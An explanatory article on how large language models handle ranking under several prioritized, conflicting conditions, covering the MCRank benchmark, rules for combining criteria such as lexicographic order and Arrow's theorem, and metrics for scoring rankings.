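# How language models fail at ranking under several conflicting conditions, and how to measure it

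## What it means to rank items under several conditions

Multi-conditional ranking is the task of ordering a short list of items by several requirements, some more important than others, when no single order may satisfy them all. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often get the order wrong, and they do so more often as the number of items and requirements grows.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2024), in *Multi-Conditional Ranking with Large Language Models*, describe a recruiter who has a shortlist and no time to read every résumé closely. Candidates who graduated before 2015 should be lower on the list (low priority). Candidates with more years of experience in natural language processing, or NLP, should be higher (medium priority). The most over-qualified candidate should come last (high priority), because the recruiter wants to look at the others first. Suppose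 the shortlist has four names on it:

| Candidate | Years of NLP experience | Graduated |
|---|---|---|
| Okafor (the most over-qualified) | 12 | 2009 |
| Lindqvist | 7 | 2016 |
| Reyes | 4 | 2012 |
| Tan | 2 | 2019 |

Ranking by experience would put Okafor first, but the high-priority condition puts Okafor last. The recruiter has given that condition priority, so Okafor goes to the bottom and the other three keep their order by experience. The answer is Lindqvist, Reyes, Tan, Okafor. A second conflict, between graduation date and experience, is easier to miss. Graduation date would put Tan above Reyes, but experience has the higher priority, so Reyes stays above Tan.

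### The terms

A *condition* is one requirement on the order of the items. A *full condition* fixes the order of every pair of items. "Sort by years of experience" is a full condition because, barring ties, it orders all six pairs that four candidates make. A *partial condition* fixes only some pairs or places. Putting Okafor last fixes the three pairs that include Okafor, and Lindqvist, Reyes and Tan can go above in any order. The graduation condition fixes four pairs by putting both Lindqvist and Tan above Okafor and Reyes, and it allows any order within each group.

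*Priority* is the stated importance of a condition. When two conditions conflict, the ranking follows the one with higher priority. The answer above uses the lexicographic rule, under which a lower-priority condition affects the order only where the higher-priority conditions leave it undecided.

A *conflict* is a set of conditions that no single order of the given items can satisfy. Whether conditions conflict depends on the items as well as the instructions. If Okafor had spent those twelve years in management and only one of them on NLP, both conditions would put Okafor last, and the same instructions would not conflict. To find the conflicts, a person or model has to work out what each condition implies for these particular items before applying the priorities.

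A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test problems with known answers and a scoring rule, which lets researchers give different models the same test. In a ranking benchmark, the known answer is the *gold ranking*, the only order that counts as correct. With four candidates, the gold ranking is one of 24 possible orders.

The task takes its name from MCRank, a benchmark that pairs lists of three, five or seven items with one, two or three conditions. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka first posted it in 2024 and published the work in 2025 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference.

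### Who asks for such orders

Hiring is the obvious case of ranking under several conditions. SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, surveyed 1,908 of them in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. Of those surveyed, 39% had AI in their HR function and 27% had it in recruiting, where uses range from parsing résumés to matching candidates with jobs.

Recommendation also involves ranking items under several conditions. In an example from Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, a user of a film service wants suggestions sorted by length (low priority) and by IMDb score (medium priority), but wants the highest-rated film placed last (high priority) because they have already seen it. Shopping sites have a related problem. *MemRerank* (2026), a system for reordering products, gives a language model the candidate products and a short record of the shopper's preferences. The system gathers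 these preferences, whereas the film user states each condition and its priority explicitly.

Teachers are the third group. Michigan Public's *Most K-12 teachers say AI's impact on education will eclipse the internet* (2026) reports an NPR/Ipsos poll of 545 US schoolteachers, in which six in ten said they had used AI for work tasks. One biology teacher said that writing multiple-choice questions with AI took five minutes instead of an hour. Teachers might naturally ask it to order the questions too. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka imagine a teacher who wants questions on a certain topic higher up (low priority), the whole list sorted by difficulty (medium) and the hardest question last (high). Whether this request contains a conflict depends on the direction of the sort, which the teacher has not specified. Sorting from easy to hard puts the hardest question last anyway, but sorting from hard to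 easy puts it first, which conflicts with the high-priority condition.

The survey figures cover all AI use, and ordering a shortlist is a small part of that. But the stakes can be higher than in a quiz. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) points out that many public services depend on ranking people when resources are scarce: caseworkers decide which households get limited housing help, and triage nurses decide which patients are seen first.

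### How a language model writes an order

A language model processes the whole request, including the items and conditions, and then generates its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each token is added to the text the model uses to compute the next one, and the model cannot change it later. Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) write in *Thinking into the Future* that training a model this way "forces the model to commit at every step".

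For the recruiter's list, the model therefore has to write "Lindqvist" before any other name. Lindqvist is not at the top or bottom of either column in the table. To choose that name, the model has to work out that Okafor leads on experience, that Okafor is also the over-qualified candidate, that the condition about last place takes priority, and that Lindqvist is next in line. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka make the same point about conditions such as "the last item in the sorted list should appear in the first place", where the model needs the finished order to write its first entry. They suggest this is the likely reason models do badly on such conditions, but they did not test it.

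This is partly right. A model can prepare something internally without writing it down. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal computations as it completed a rhyming couplet, and found that it had selected a rhyme word before starting the second line. When the researchers suppressed the internal representation of the planned word, "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

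Later work suggests that this ability varies between models. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, ran a similar test on three families of open models. They replaced the model's internal state at the line break with the state from a run with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the swap changed the ending to the other rhyme in up to 63% of samples. In Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3 models of up to 70 billion, it had almost no effect. The largest of these also held information about the coming rhyme at that point but did not use it.

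*Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) measured how well a model's internal state predicts the tokens it will write later. It found that prediction is much weaker for tokens further ahead and improves as the model writes more. If ranking behaves the same way, the first item is at the greatest disadvantage, because the model writes it before it has produced any output of its own.

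None of these experiments involved ranking, and a rhyme is only one word, whereas seven items can be ordered in 5,040 ways. Still, the experiments suggest that models can't rely much on silent planning for a task like this one. In further support, Noci and colleagues found that training models to compute several steps ahead before committing to a token substantially improved their performance on mazes and Sudoku, which require foresight.

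A simple way around the problem is to let the model write out its working first. Anthropic noted in March 2025 that models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet could already "think out loud" at length before a final answer. Such a model can draft an order by experience, move Okafor from the top to the bottom, and then give the answer. The choice of first item constrains the model most when the prompt forbids any working, and MCRank's basic ranking prompts tell the model to give no explanation.

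### Two neighbouring tasks

Researchers have studied ranking with language models mostly for search. A search system first retrieves many candidate documents with a fast, rough method, and then a second component, the *reranker*, puts them in a better order. *The Evolution of Reranking Models in Information Retrieval* (Pandit, Mahendru and colleagues, 2025) sorts reranking methods into three kinds. A pointwise method scores each document separately, a pairwise method compares documents two at a time, and a listwise method handles the whole list at once.

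*Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* (2023) showed that a model can do listwise ranking with only a prompt. Each passage gets a number, and the model lists the numbers in descending order of relevance to the query. The experiments reordered the top 100 passages for each query. ChatGPT could not take in that many at once, so it ranked 20 at a time, starting at the bottom of the list and moving up in steps of ten. GPT-4 beat a purpose-built reranker by 2.7 and 2.3 points on two standard collections of test queries.

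We can infer little from that success about the recruiter's request. Document ranking uses one query and one scale, ordering documents from most to least relevant. The usual scores give most of the credit for the first few places, so errors near the hundredth place barely lower them. In the recruiter's list, the most important instruction is about the last place. Working upward through the list in batches also depends on the single scale, because a good passage moves up from batch to batch. The method would fail if a condition sent the best item to the end, because it would already have moved past the end of the list by the time it found that item.

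The right answer also comes from a different source. For one of its test sets, *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* had people grade each passage as irrelevant, partly relevant or relevant. MCRank derives the correct ranking from recorded facts about the items, such as a birth date or a deadline, and the stated priorities.

Even one standard can give trouble. *Can LLMs Rank?* reviews several studies in which models compared items two at a time and often produced circles, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, from which no order follows. With several criteria the difficulty grows. *RARE* (2026), which needed to rank pieces of text by up to five measures of quality, starts from the position that weighing all the criteria in a single prompt gives unstable results. Its remedy is to rank the candidates on each criterion in a separate prompt and add up the reciprocals of the ranks:

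$$s(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{\mathrm{rank}_i(x)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of criteria and $\mathrm{rank}_i(x)$ is the place of candidate $x$ on criterion $i$. The formula is a sensible way to balance the criteria, but the recruiter did not ask for a balance. A candidate who is first on one criterion and fourth on another scores 1.25, and a candidate who is second on both scores 1. The first candidate wins regardless of which criterion matters more, because the formula does not account for priority. The formula also needs a complete ranking on every criterion, which a partial condition does not supply.

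The other related field is the large body of work on whether models follow instructions about the form of a text. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known benchmark, IFEval, which has 541 prompts and 25 kinds of instruction that a short program can check, such as a minimum word count, a required keyword or a ban on commas. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) describes its successors IFBench, which has 58 kinds of constraint, and FollowBench, which also covers content and style, raises the difficulty level by level and uses a language model as the judge.

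Instructions about form are mostly independent, so a model can forget a required keyword and still get the word count right. Conditions on an order all affect the same few positions, so one mistake can misplace several items. For example, a model that overlooks only the condition about the over-qualified candidate writes Okafor, Lindqvist, Reyes, Tan, which puts all four in the wrong place.

Zhou and colleagues saw that randomly combined instructions in IFEval might contradict each other, as when one requires five paragraphs and another fewer than 20 words. They used a language model to find and remove illogical prompts, then checked the rest by hand. MCRank instead keeps the contradictions and adds priorities to settle them.

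### What could be doing the damage

Models could fail because the list is longer, because there are more conditions, or because the conditions conflict, and these changes tend to occur together. Going from three items to seven raises the number of possible orders from 6 to 5,040 and the number of pairs from 3 to 21, so two conditions can disagree about more pairs. Adding a condition lengthens the instructions and often introduces a conflict. A falling score alone is therefore not enough to identify the cause.

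*Rethinking Ranking*, Megagon Labs' plain-language account of Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's work there, attributes the failures to the need to prioritize conditions and apply them in sequence. That may be so, but some loss comes from the number of requirements alone. In the 2023 IFEval tests by Zhou and colleagues, which used prompts with conflicting instructions removed, GPT-4 followed 83.6% of the individual instructions but met every instruction in only 76.9% of the prompts.

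To tell the causes apart, researchers could compare equally large sets of conditions with and without a conflict, then lengthen the list while keeping the conditions fixed. They would also need a baseline with one condition and a short list, because a model that does not know which of two people is older will get the order wrong however well it handles priorities. The recruiter's best remedy depends on the cause. If the errors come from the length of the list, shortening it would help. If they come from the number of conditions, giving them to the model one at a time might help. If they come from a conflict between conditions, the recruiter would do better to state which one takes priority.

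## Which order is correct when conditions conflict

Saying which condition has priority settles a conflict only if there is also a rule for applying priorities. The recruiter's list followed the lexicographic rule, which usually gives one correct answer. But that rule fails on some ordinary-sounding requests, and other reasonable rules give different answers.

Suppose a user types five cities (Rome, Lagos, Berlin, Nairobi, Montreal) and sets three conditions:

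- Low priority: sort by character count, shortest first.
- Medium priority: African cities first.
- High priority: the last item moves to the front.

### Orders and conflicts

The notation $x \succ y$ means that x comes before y. Chomicki's *Database Querying under Changing Preferences* defines a strict partial order as one in which no item comes before itself, and if x comes before y and y before z, then x comes before z. It defines a total order as a strict partial order in which, of any two different items, one comes before the other.

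A finished ranking is a total order. Sorting by character count also gives a total order here, because the five names all have different lengths, from four to eight characters. "African cities first" gives only a partial order. It fixes the order of the six pairs that contain one African and one non-African city, and leaves the other four pairs open. Of the 120 possible orders, 12 satisfy it.

"African cities first" also sorts the cities into tiers, with a fixed order between tiers and none within them. Mathematicians call this a weak order, and conditions about a property of the items, such as a date or a place, normally have this form. A condition about one pair, such as "Nairobi before Lagos", is not a weak order, because it doesn't rank Berlin against either city but does rank Nairobi above Lagos.

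Chomicki describes a conflict as two relations that order the same pair differently. Character count and "African cities first" conflict on three pairs: Rome and Lagos, Rome and Nairobi, Berlin and Nairobi. But conditions can be incompatible even when no two of them order the same pair differently, as with "Rome before Lagos", "Lagos before Berlin" and "Berlin before Rome".

The exact test is to collect all the required pairs and look for a cycle. Spyratos and Meghini (2010) use this test for consistency in *Combining Preference Relations*. No list can satisfy every pair in a cycle. Without a cycle, some item has nothing that must come before it. Writing that item first, removing it, and repeating until no items remain gives a list that satisfies every pair.

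### The lexicographic rule and the stable sort

For each pair of items, the lexicographic rule follows the highest-priority condition that orders the pair. With two conditions, where $\succ_1$ has priority over $\succ_2$, Chomicki writes it like this:

$$x \succ y \iff x \succ_1 y \;\text{ or }\; (y \not\succ_1 x \text{ and } x \succ_2 y)$$

Dictionaries work the same way. The second letter matters only when two words share the first.

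Nobody needs to check all ten pairs of cities one at a time, because a *stable sort* gives the same result. A stable sort leaves items that tie in their current order. Dalke and Hettinger, in *Sorting HOW TO*, a guide to sorting in the programming language Python, explain how to use this for several criteria. To order students by grade, and by age within each grade, sort by age first and then by grade. The less important criterion goes first. For the cities, that means working from low priority to high:

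| Condition applied | List afterwards |
|---|---|
| Low: character count | Rome, Lagos, Berlin, Nairobi, Montreal |
| Medium: African cities first | Lagos, Nairobi, Rome, Berlin, Montreal |
| High: last item to the front | Montreal, Lagos, Nairobi, Rome, Berlin |

The first step changes nothing only because the user happened to type the cities in order of length.

This works because each pair ends up ordered by the highest-priority condition that separates it. The step that sorts by that condition puts the pair in the right order, whatever the earlier steps did. Later steps sort by higher-priority conditions, none of which separates the pair, so a stable sort keeps that order. Rome and Berlin, for example, are both outside Africa, so the second step keeps the order they had from the first.

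Applying the conditions from highest priority to lowest gives a different list. Moving the last item to the front produces Montreal, Rome, Lagos, Berlin, Nairobi. Putting African cities first then gives Lagos, Nairobi, Montreal, Rome, Berlin. Finally, the sort by character count undoes both steps and returns Rome, Lagos, Berlin, Nairobi, Montreal, with only Lagos in its correct place. This mistake is easy to make because it is usually good advice to deal with the most important thing first. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka avoid it in their step-by-step method by telling the model to arrange the conditions from lowest priority to highest.

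The argument for the stable sort assumes that every condition sorts the items into tiers. Without tiers, priority may not be enough to determine the order. Suppose the only high-priority condition is "Nairobi before Lagos" and the low-priority one is character count. The conditions disagree about that pair, so Nairobi goes before Lagos. But character count still puts Lagos before Berlin and Berlin before Nairobi, which creates a cycle. The user could accept Rome, Nairobi, Lagos, Berlin, Montreal or Rome, Berlin, Nairobi, Lagos, Montreal. Each order goes against character count on one more pair, and the request gives no reason to prefer either. Chomicki gives an abstract example with the same structure, in which the conflict reappears once the remaining preferences are chained together.

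### Conditions that make no difference

A full condition orders every pair, so the conditions below it have no effect. Suppose the user replaces "African cities first" with "sort from south to north". The cities then run Nairobi, Lagos, Rome, Montreal, Berlin, and moving the last one to the front gives Berlin, Nairobi, Lagos, Rome, Montreal. Only two of the user's three conditions affect the answer. Replacing the character count with an alphabetical sort would give the same list.

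One condition in the recruiter's request also had no effect. The four candidates had different amounts of experience, so there were no ties for graduation date to break. All three everyday scenarios that Pezeshkpour and Hruschka describe include a sort at medium priority, by experience, IMDb score or difficulty, so the low-priority condition can only break ties. This may be what the film user wants, since they prefer shorter films but don't mind longer ones.

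A partial condition overrides less of the other conditions. In the original request, the character count still determines the order of two pairs in the final list, Lagos before Nairobi and Rome before Berlin. It also makes Montreal the last item, and therefore the city that moves to the front.

Some conditions don't change the order of a particular list. "African cities first" has no effect on a list of European capitals, and "Montreal last" has no effect on a list that already ends with Montreal. In MCRank, the low-priority condition is always a character count, which has no effect when the medium-priority condition is something like sorting by birthday. The number of conditions in a prompt is therefore a poor guide to how hard the ranking is. Adding a condition that has no effect doesn't make the correct order more complicated, but a model may still do worse, perhaps because it applies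 the priorities wrongly or because the longer prompt distracts it.

### Conditions that refer to their own result

The high-priority condition in the example is a simplified version of one in MCRank: "Last item in the final sorted order should appear in the beginning." No list of two or more different items can literally meet this condition, because the same item would have to be both last and first. Of three related conditions in MCRank, one requires the first item of the final order to be at the end, which is also impossible. The other two require the first item to be at the beginning and the last item to be at the end, which is true of every list.

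These conditions make sense only as operations on an existing order. The reader has to take "final sorted order" to mean the order the other conditions produce, and then move an item within it. If there are no other conditions, the only order available is the one in which the user typed the items.

A list that meets a requirement needs no further change, but repeating an operation can change the list again. Here, a model that checks its correct answer against the wording will find Montreal at the front and Berlin at the end, and may conclude that it has made a mistake. If it moves Berlin to the front, it gets Berlin, Montreal, Lagos, Nairobi, Rome, and now Rome is in the wrong place by the same test. After five such repairs, the list is back where it started.

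The wording also doesn't specify what happens to the other items. A model could swap the first and last items, giving Montreal, Nairobi, Rome, Berlin, Lagos. This puts the last item at the beginning, but it also moves Lagos behind three cities unnecessarily. The lexicographic rule excludes the swap because the high-priority condition doesn't determine the order of the other four cities.

The operation also depends on the whole list. If the user adds Copenhagen, which has ten characters, it becomes the last item and moves to the front, and Montreal drops from first place to last.

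Another MCRank condition, that a named item "should be the last from right", is ambiguous in a simpler way. If you count from the right, the last item you reach is the leftmost, so the named item goes first. But a hurried reader could take the phrase to mean the last item on the right, which would put it at the end. Suppose the condition names Rome and applies after the first two steps of the example. Counting gives Rome, Lagos, Nairobi, Berlin, Montreal, while the other reading gives Lagos, Nairobi, Berlin, Montreal, Rome, so every city is in a different position. Counting is the better reading because it also makes sense of the companion condition "last from left", which then means the end of the list. Still, some of the errors that models make on these conditions may come from misreading awkward English, not from failing to rank correctly.

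### Other rules for combining criteria

The labels "low", "medium" and "high" do not by themselves imply the lexicographic rule. MCRank's basic ranking prompts give the model the conditions without explaining how priorities work. In its account of the benchmark, Megagon Labs calls the conditions "prioritized" in one place and "weighted" in another, and one of its examples, "only considering easy questions", is a filter. Prioritizing, weighting and filtering are different rules that can produce different lists.

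The table applies five rules to the cities, using only two criteria: being in Africa and having a short name.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Lexicographic, Africa first | Lagos, Nairobi, Rome, Berlin, Montreal |
| Weighted sum: 2 points for Africa, minus 1 per character | Lagos, Rome, Nairobi, Berlin, Montreal |
| Hard limit to Africa, then shortest first | Lagos, Nairobi |
| Pareto dominance | Montreal last, with five possible orders |
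| Sum of reciprocal ranks | Lagos, Rome, Nairobi, Berlin, Montreal |

A *weighted sum* allows trade-offs. Nairobi gets two points for being in Africa but loses three to Rome because its name is three letters longer, so Rome moves ahead. Any weight above three for Africa would restore the lexicographic order. But no fixed weight can reproduce a strict priority on every list, because the threshold depends on the items. If the user added Antananarivo, which has twelve characters, the weight would have to exceed eight to keep every African city ahead of Rome.

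Weights suit a recruiter who would accept a year's less experience in exchange for a more recent degree. They do not suit every set of preferences, because numerical scores can represent only weak orders. In *Preference Queries*, Chomicki (2002) gives the example of a shopper who prefers the cheaper of two copies of the same book and has no preference between different books. Three sellers offer one book at $13.50, $14.75 and $18.80, and one of them also offers a different book. The different book would need the same score as each of the three copies, but those copies need different scores.

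A *hard limit* removes items that fail a test and ranks the rest by another criterion. Limiting the list to African cities leaves Lagos and Nairobi in the same order as the lexicographic rule does, but removes the other three cities. The difference matters most when no item passes the test. Given a list of European capitals, the hard limit would return an empty list, while the lexicographic rule would return all the capitals in order of name length.

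*Pareto dominance* ranks one item above another only if the first is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. It needs no priorities or weights, but it can leave pairs undecided. Here it leaves undecided the three pairs on which the two conditions conflict: Rome and Lagos, Rome and Nairobi, and Berlin and Nairobi. Dominance is therefore more useful for spotting bad choices than for producing a full ranking. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026), an audit of AI housing recommendations, uses it this way, counting a recommended flat as a mistake if another is cheaper, has a shorter commute and has at least as many bedrooms.

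The result of *rank fusion*, which *RARE* does by adding reciprocals of ranks, can depend on how tied items are numbered, a choice the user doesn't know about. The table counts the three cities outside Africa as joint third on that criterion. Counting them as joint second would tie Lagos and Rome at 1.5 points each.

The Borda count, an older form of fusion, has a further problem in that it can reverse the order of two items even when no voter changes how they order those two. It gives four points for first place among four items, three for second, and so on. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), two voters rank the items B, A, C, D and one ranks them A, B, C, D, so B beats A by 11 points to 10. If the third voter, who already ranks A above B, moves B to the bottom, A wins by 10 points to 9. The same thing happens when criteria take the place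 of voters.

### Criteria without priorities

Suppose now that the user gives three criteria for Rome, Lagos and Berlin and does not rank the criteria by importance:

| Criterion | Order |
|---|---|
| Shorter name first | Rome, Lagos, Berlin |
| Larger population first | Lagos, Berlin, Rome |
| Further north first | Berlin, Rome, Lagos |

Letting the majority of criteria decide each pair can produce a cycle. Rome beats Lagos on name and latitude, Lagos beats Berlin on name and population, and Berlin beats Rome on population and latitude, so no ranking follows. Fusion ties all three cities, because each has one first place, one second and one third. Dominance does not order any pair, because no city beats another on every criterion.

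The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox for voters in 1785. In 1954 Kenneth May used it to explain why a single person sometimes prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. When comparing two options, the person may choose whichever is better on more criteria.

Kenneth Arrow showed that the trouble goes beyond majority voting. His theorem concerns procedures that turn several rankings of the same items into one, and it sets five requirements:

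1. The procedure works for any combination of rankings.
2. It always produces an ordering, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
3. If every ranking puts x above y, so does the result.
4. The order of x and y in the result depends only on how the separate rankings order x and y.
5. No single ranking is a "dictator", meaning that the result always follows it wherever it has a strict preference.

With three or more items, no procedure meets all five. The Borda count fails the fourth, and the lexicographic rule fails the fifth because the top criterion always prevails and the others only break its ties. That would be a serious objection in an election, but it is much less of one when a user has said which criterion matters most, because the user has then asked for a "dictator" in Arrow's sense. *Operators and Laws for Combining Preference Relations* (2002) proves that the lexicographic rule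 is the only way of combining preference relations that satisfies a set of natural conditions similar to Arrow's.

The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that the theorem does not carry over from people to moral criteria. She reasoned that a moral criterion, unlike a voter, can rank given options in only one way, so it makes no sense to demand a procedure that works for any combination of rankings. The same could be said of character counts and latitudes. The objection is reasonable for one fixed list, but it is weaker for a chatbot or a benchmark, which needs one rule for whatever items come next, because the same criteria can produce a quite different combination of rankings on new items. In any case, the cycle among the three cities doesn't depend on the theorem.

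More information from the user breaks the cycle. If the name has top priority, the answer is Rome, Lagos, Berlin. If population does, it is Lagos, Berlin, Rome, and if latitude does, it is Berlin, Rome, Lagos. Grades on a common scale, such as "good" and "poor", can also work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that ranking items by their median grade meets versions of all five requirements adapted to grades. Weights are another option, but they require measurements that are comparable across criteria. The economist Amartya Sen proved that the impossibility otherwise remains, even if each criterion is measured precisely. For the cities, someone would have to decide how many degrees of latitude one character is worth.

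## How to score a ranking

Once the lexicographic rule has produced a gold ranking, a short program can compare a model's answer with it. Wrong answers are harder to score than correct ones because a list can be wrong in many ways, and every scoring rule misses some of them.

### Exact match and average accuracy

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka use two main scores for MCRank. *Exact match* gives 1 to an answer that has every item in its correct place and 0 to any other answer. *Average accuracy* is the share of items that are in their correct place. Let $g_j$ be the item in place $j$ of the gold ranking and $a_j$ the item the model put there. For a list of $n$ items:

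$$\text{exact match} = \prod_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}(a_j = g_j) \qquad\qquad \text{average accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}(a_j = g_j)$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ stands for 1 if the equation in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. The benchmark reports the mean of each score over all its problems.

The gold ranking for the five cities is Montreal, Lagos, Nairobi, Rome, Berlin. An answer that swaps Rome and Berlin scores 0 on exact match and 60% on average accuracy. No wrong order of five cities can score above 60% on average accuracy, because a misplaced city always takes another city's place.

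Search researchers commonly use two other scores. *Mean reciprocal rank* (MRR) looks only at the first relevant result. It gives 1 if that result is in first place, 1/2 if it is in second, 1/3 if it is in third, and averages over all queries. *Normalized discounted cumulative gain* (nDCG) uses the whole list. Each result has a relevance grade $r_j$, which counts for less the further down the list the result appears:

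$$\text{nDCG} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{r_j}{\log_2(j+1)}$$

Here $Z$ is the sum for the best possible order, so a perfect list scores 1.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka reject nDCG and MRR because items in MCRank's gold rankings don't necessarily become less relevant from top to bottom. Suppose the candidates in the recruiter's list, in the correct order of Lindqvist, Reyes, Tan and Okafor, get grades of 4, 3, 2 and 1. An answer that puts Okafor third and Tan last breaks the high-priority condition, but its nDCG is 0.99. An answer that puts Reyes ahead of Lindqvist breaks only the medium-priority condition, but its nDCG is 0.95. The less important mistake lowers nDCG about five times as much. If Lindqvist is the only relevant result, MRR ignores the order of the other three candidates.

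### What a random order scores

A list of $n$ items has $n!$ possible orders. If only one is correct, a random order has a $1/n!$ chance of matching it exactly. Each item in a random order has a $1/n$ chance of being in its correct place, so on average one item is correctly placed, however long the list is, and the expected average accuracy is $1/n$.

| Items | Chance level, exact match | Chance level, average accuracy |
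|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| 5 | 0.83% | 20% |
| 7 | 0.02% | 14.3% |

The score from random guessing falls as the number of items grows, and any curve of accuracy against number of items includes this fall. A model that orders a fifth of the problems correctly at every length and shuffles the items in the rest would have an exact match of 33.3% for three items, 20.7% for five and 20.0% for seven. Its average accuracy would go from 46.7% to 36.0% and then 31.4%. Both scores fall, although the model's ability is the same at every length.

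A simple correction is to subtract the chance level $c$ from the score $s$ and rescale the result:

$$\frac{s - c}{1 - c}$$

A model that always shuffles now gets 0 on average, a perfect model gets 1, and the imaginary model gets 0.2 at every length.

The correction matters most for short lists. With three short items and three conditions, Mistral 7B, a small open model, had an average accuracy of 32.2% on MCRank. A random order would get 33.3%, so this score is not evidence that the model can rank.

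The chance level also depends on how many orders count as correct. If the user's only condition were "African cities first", 12 of the 120 orders would satisfy it, so a random order would succeed 10% of the time. This matters for MCRank's single-condition problems. When the condition is about an item's position or location, GPT-4's exact match and average accuracy are identical at every list length, which would be very unlikely if the scoring covered every place in the list. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka apparently score only the placement that the condition asks for. If that condition concerns one item, the chance level is $1/n$. With a second condition, the whole order counts, so the chance level for seven items drops from 14.3% to 0.02%. Part of any fall in accuracy between one condition and two therefore comes from a stricter test.

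### Comparing wrong answers

*Kendall's tau*, which the statistician Maurice Kendall developed in 1938, compares pairs of items instead of places. If $C$ is the number of pairs that the answer puts in the correct order and $D$ is the number it puts in the wrong order, then:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Tau is 1 for the gold ranking, −1 for its reverse, and 0 on average for random orders. The table shows the scores of four wrong answers to the five-city request.

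| Mistake | Answer | Correct places | Correct pairs | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omits the high-priority condition | Lagos, Nairobi, Rome, Berlin, Montreal | 0 of 5 | 6 of 10 | 0.2 |
| Omits the medium-priority condition | Montreal, Rome, Lagos, Berlin, Nairobi | 1 of 5 | 7 of 10 | 0.4 |
| Swaps the first and last items instead of moving the last | Montreal, Nairobi, Rome, Berlin, Lagos | 1 of 5 | 7 of 10 | 0.4 |
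| Applies the priorities in reverse | Rome, Lagos, Berlin, Nairobi, Montreal | 1 of 5 | 3 of 10 | −0.4 |

Exact match is 0 for all four answers. Average accuracy is lowest for the first answer, although only one city is out of order, because Montreal is at the wrong end and pushes every other city up one place. The answer with reversed priorities scores higher, at 20%, because Lagos happens to be in its correct place, second. Tau corrects this by scoring the reversed answer well below the others. But it gives the same score to the second and third answers, which come from quite different mistakes.

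Tau also penalizes the same mistake less in longer lists. Leaving one item at the wrong end of an otherwise correct list gives a tau of $1 - 4/n$, which is −0.33 for three items, 0.2 for five and 0.43 for seven. A model that made this mistake every time would seem to improve as the list grew.

None of these scores detects that a model ignored a condition if its ranking is still correct. The user typed the cities in order of length, so a model that ignores the low-priority condition still gives the gold ranking. A test can catch this by presenting the same cities in several starting orders.

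The answers so far have all contained the right five cities, but models sometimes drop items or invent new ones, and average accuracy handles these errors badly. If a model leaves out Montreal and gets everything else right, every remaining city moves up a place and the score is zero. *SortBench* (Herbold, 2025), a benchmark that asks models to sort lists of up to 256 numbers or words, scores order and content separately. Its order score averages the share of all pairs in the right order and the share of neighbouring pairs in the right order. A single misplaced item can affect many pairs but few neighbouring ones. When Montreal is at the wrong end, for example, four of the ten pairs are wrong, but only one of the four neighbouring pairs. A faithfulness score counts missing and added items, and a third score measures whether the output is in a readable format.

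Scoring order and faithfulness separately helped Herbold explain a strange result from o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. When it had to sort number words such as "one" and "two" alphabetically, the model often converted them to digits and sorted those, so its order score stayed very high while its faithfulness score fell.

Herbold's total score is harder to interpret. It averages the order and faithfulness scores, then multiplies the result by the format score. A program that shuffled the list and returned it in the right format would get 0.5 for order and 1 for faithfulness, for a total of 0.75. Llama 3.1 got a lower total on the basic tasks, 0.727, because it lost items and made formatting mistakes, even though its order score was 0.989.

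### Scoring each condition separately

A score for each condition should show more directly what went wrong, but checking the finished list against each condition and counting how many it meets doesn't work when conditions conflict. A condition that the model rightly overrode is counted as a failure. The gold ranking for the cities puts Montreal first, as the high-priority condition requires. It doesn't put the African cities first, and it isn't in order of character count, so it meets one condition out of three. Each of the four wrong answers in the table also meets exactly one, so they get the same score as the right answer.

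The coding benchmark *ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) has this problem. It tests whether coding agents, which edit software and run commands on their own, follow a developer's requirements as they work. Some requirements deliberately conflict, and the developer says which has priority. The agent passes the priority check if it meets the more important requirement, whether or not it meets the other one. But the strictest score counts a success only if the agent meets every requirement, including the one it was right to sacrifice. The best system, Claude Opus 4.8, got 19.0% on that score, and some of its failures may have been correct decisions. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this and note that a fix would need labels showing which requirements still apply after the priorities have settled the conflicts.

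*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses such labels. Its benchmark, ManyIH-Bench, gives a model conflicting instructions with numbered priorities, for example to indent code with two spaces, four spaces or tabs. An instruction is *active* if it wins its conflict and *suppressed* if it loses, and only active instructions count towards the score. Each coding problem has 12 style instructions, of which an average of six are active, so a score that counted all 12 would give a perfect answer about half marks.

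Labelling whole instructions works for indentation, because code with two-space indents can't also use tabs. In a ranking, a higher-priority condition may override only part of a lower one. The high-priority condition overrides "African cities first" on the two pairs that match Montreal with an African city, but "African cities first" still decides four other pairs. The labels therefore have to go on pairs, and each condition's score should count only the pairs it decides under the lexicographic rule. For the cities, the high-priority condition decides four pairs, the medium-priority one four and the low-priority one two.

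| Mistake | High: correct pairs of 4 | Medium: correct pairs of 4 | Low: correct pairs of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omits the high-priority condition | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Omits the medium-priority condition | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Swaps the first and last items | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Applies the priorities in reverse | 0 | 1 | 2 |

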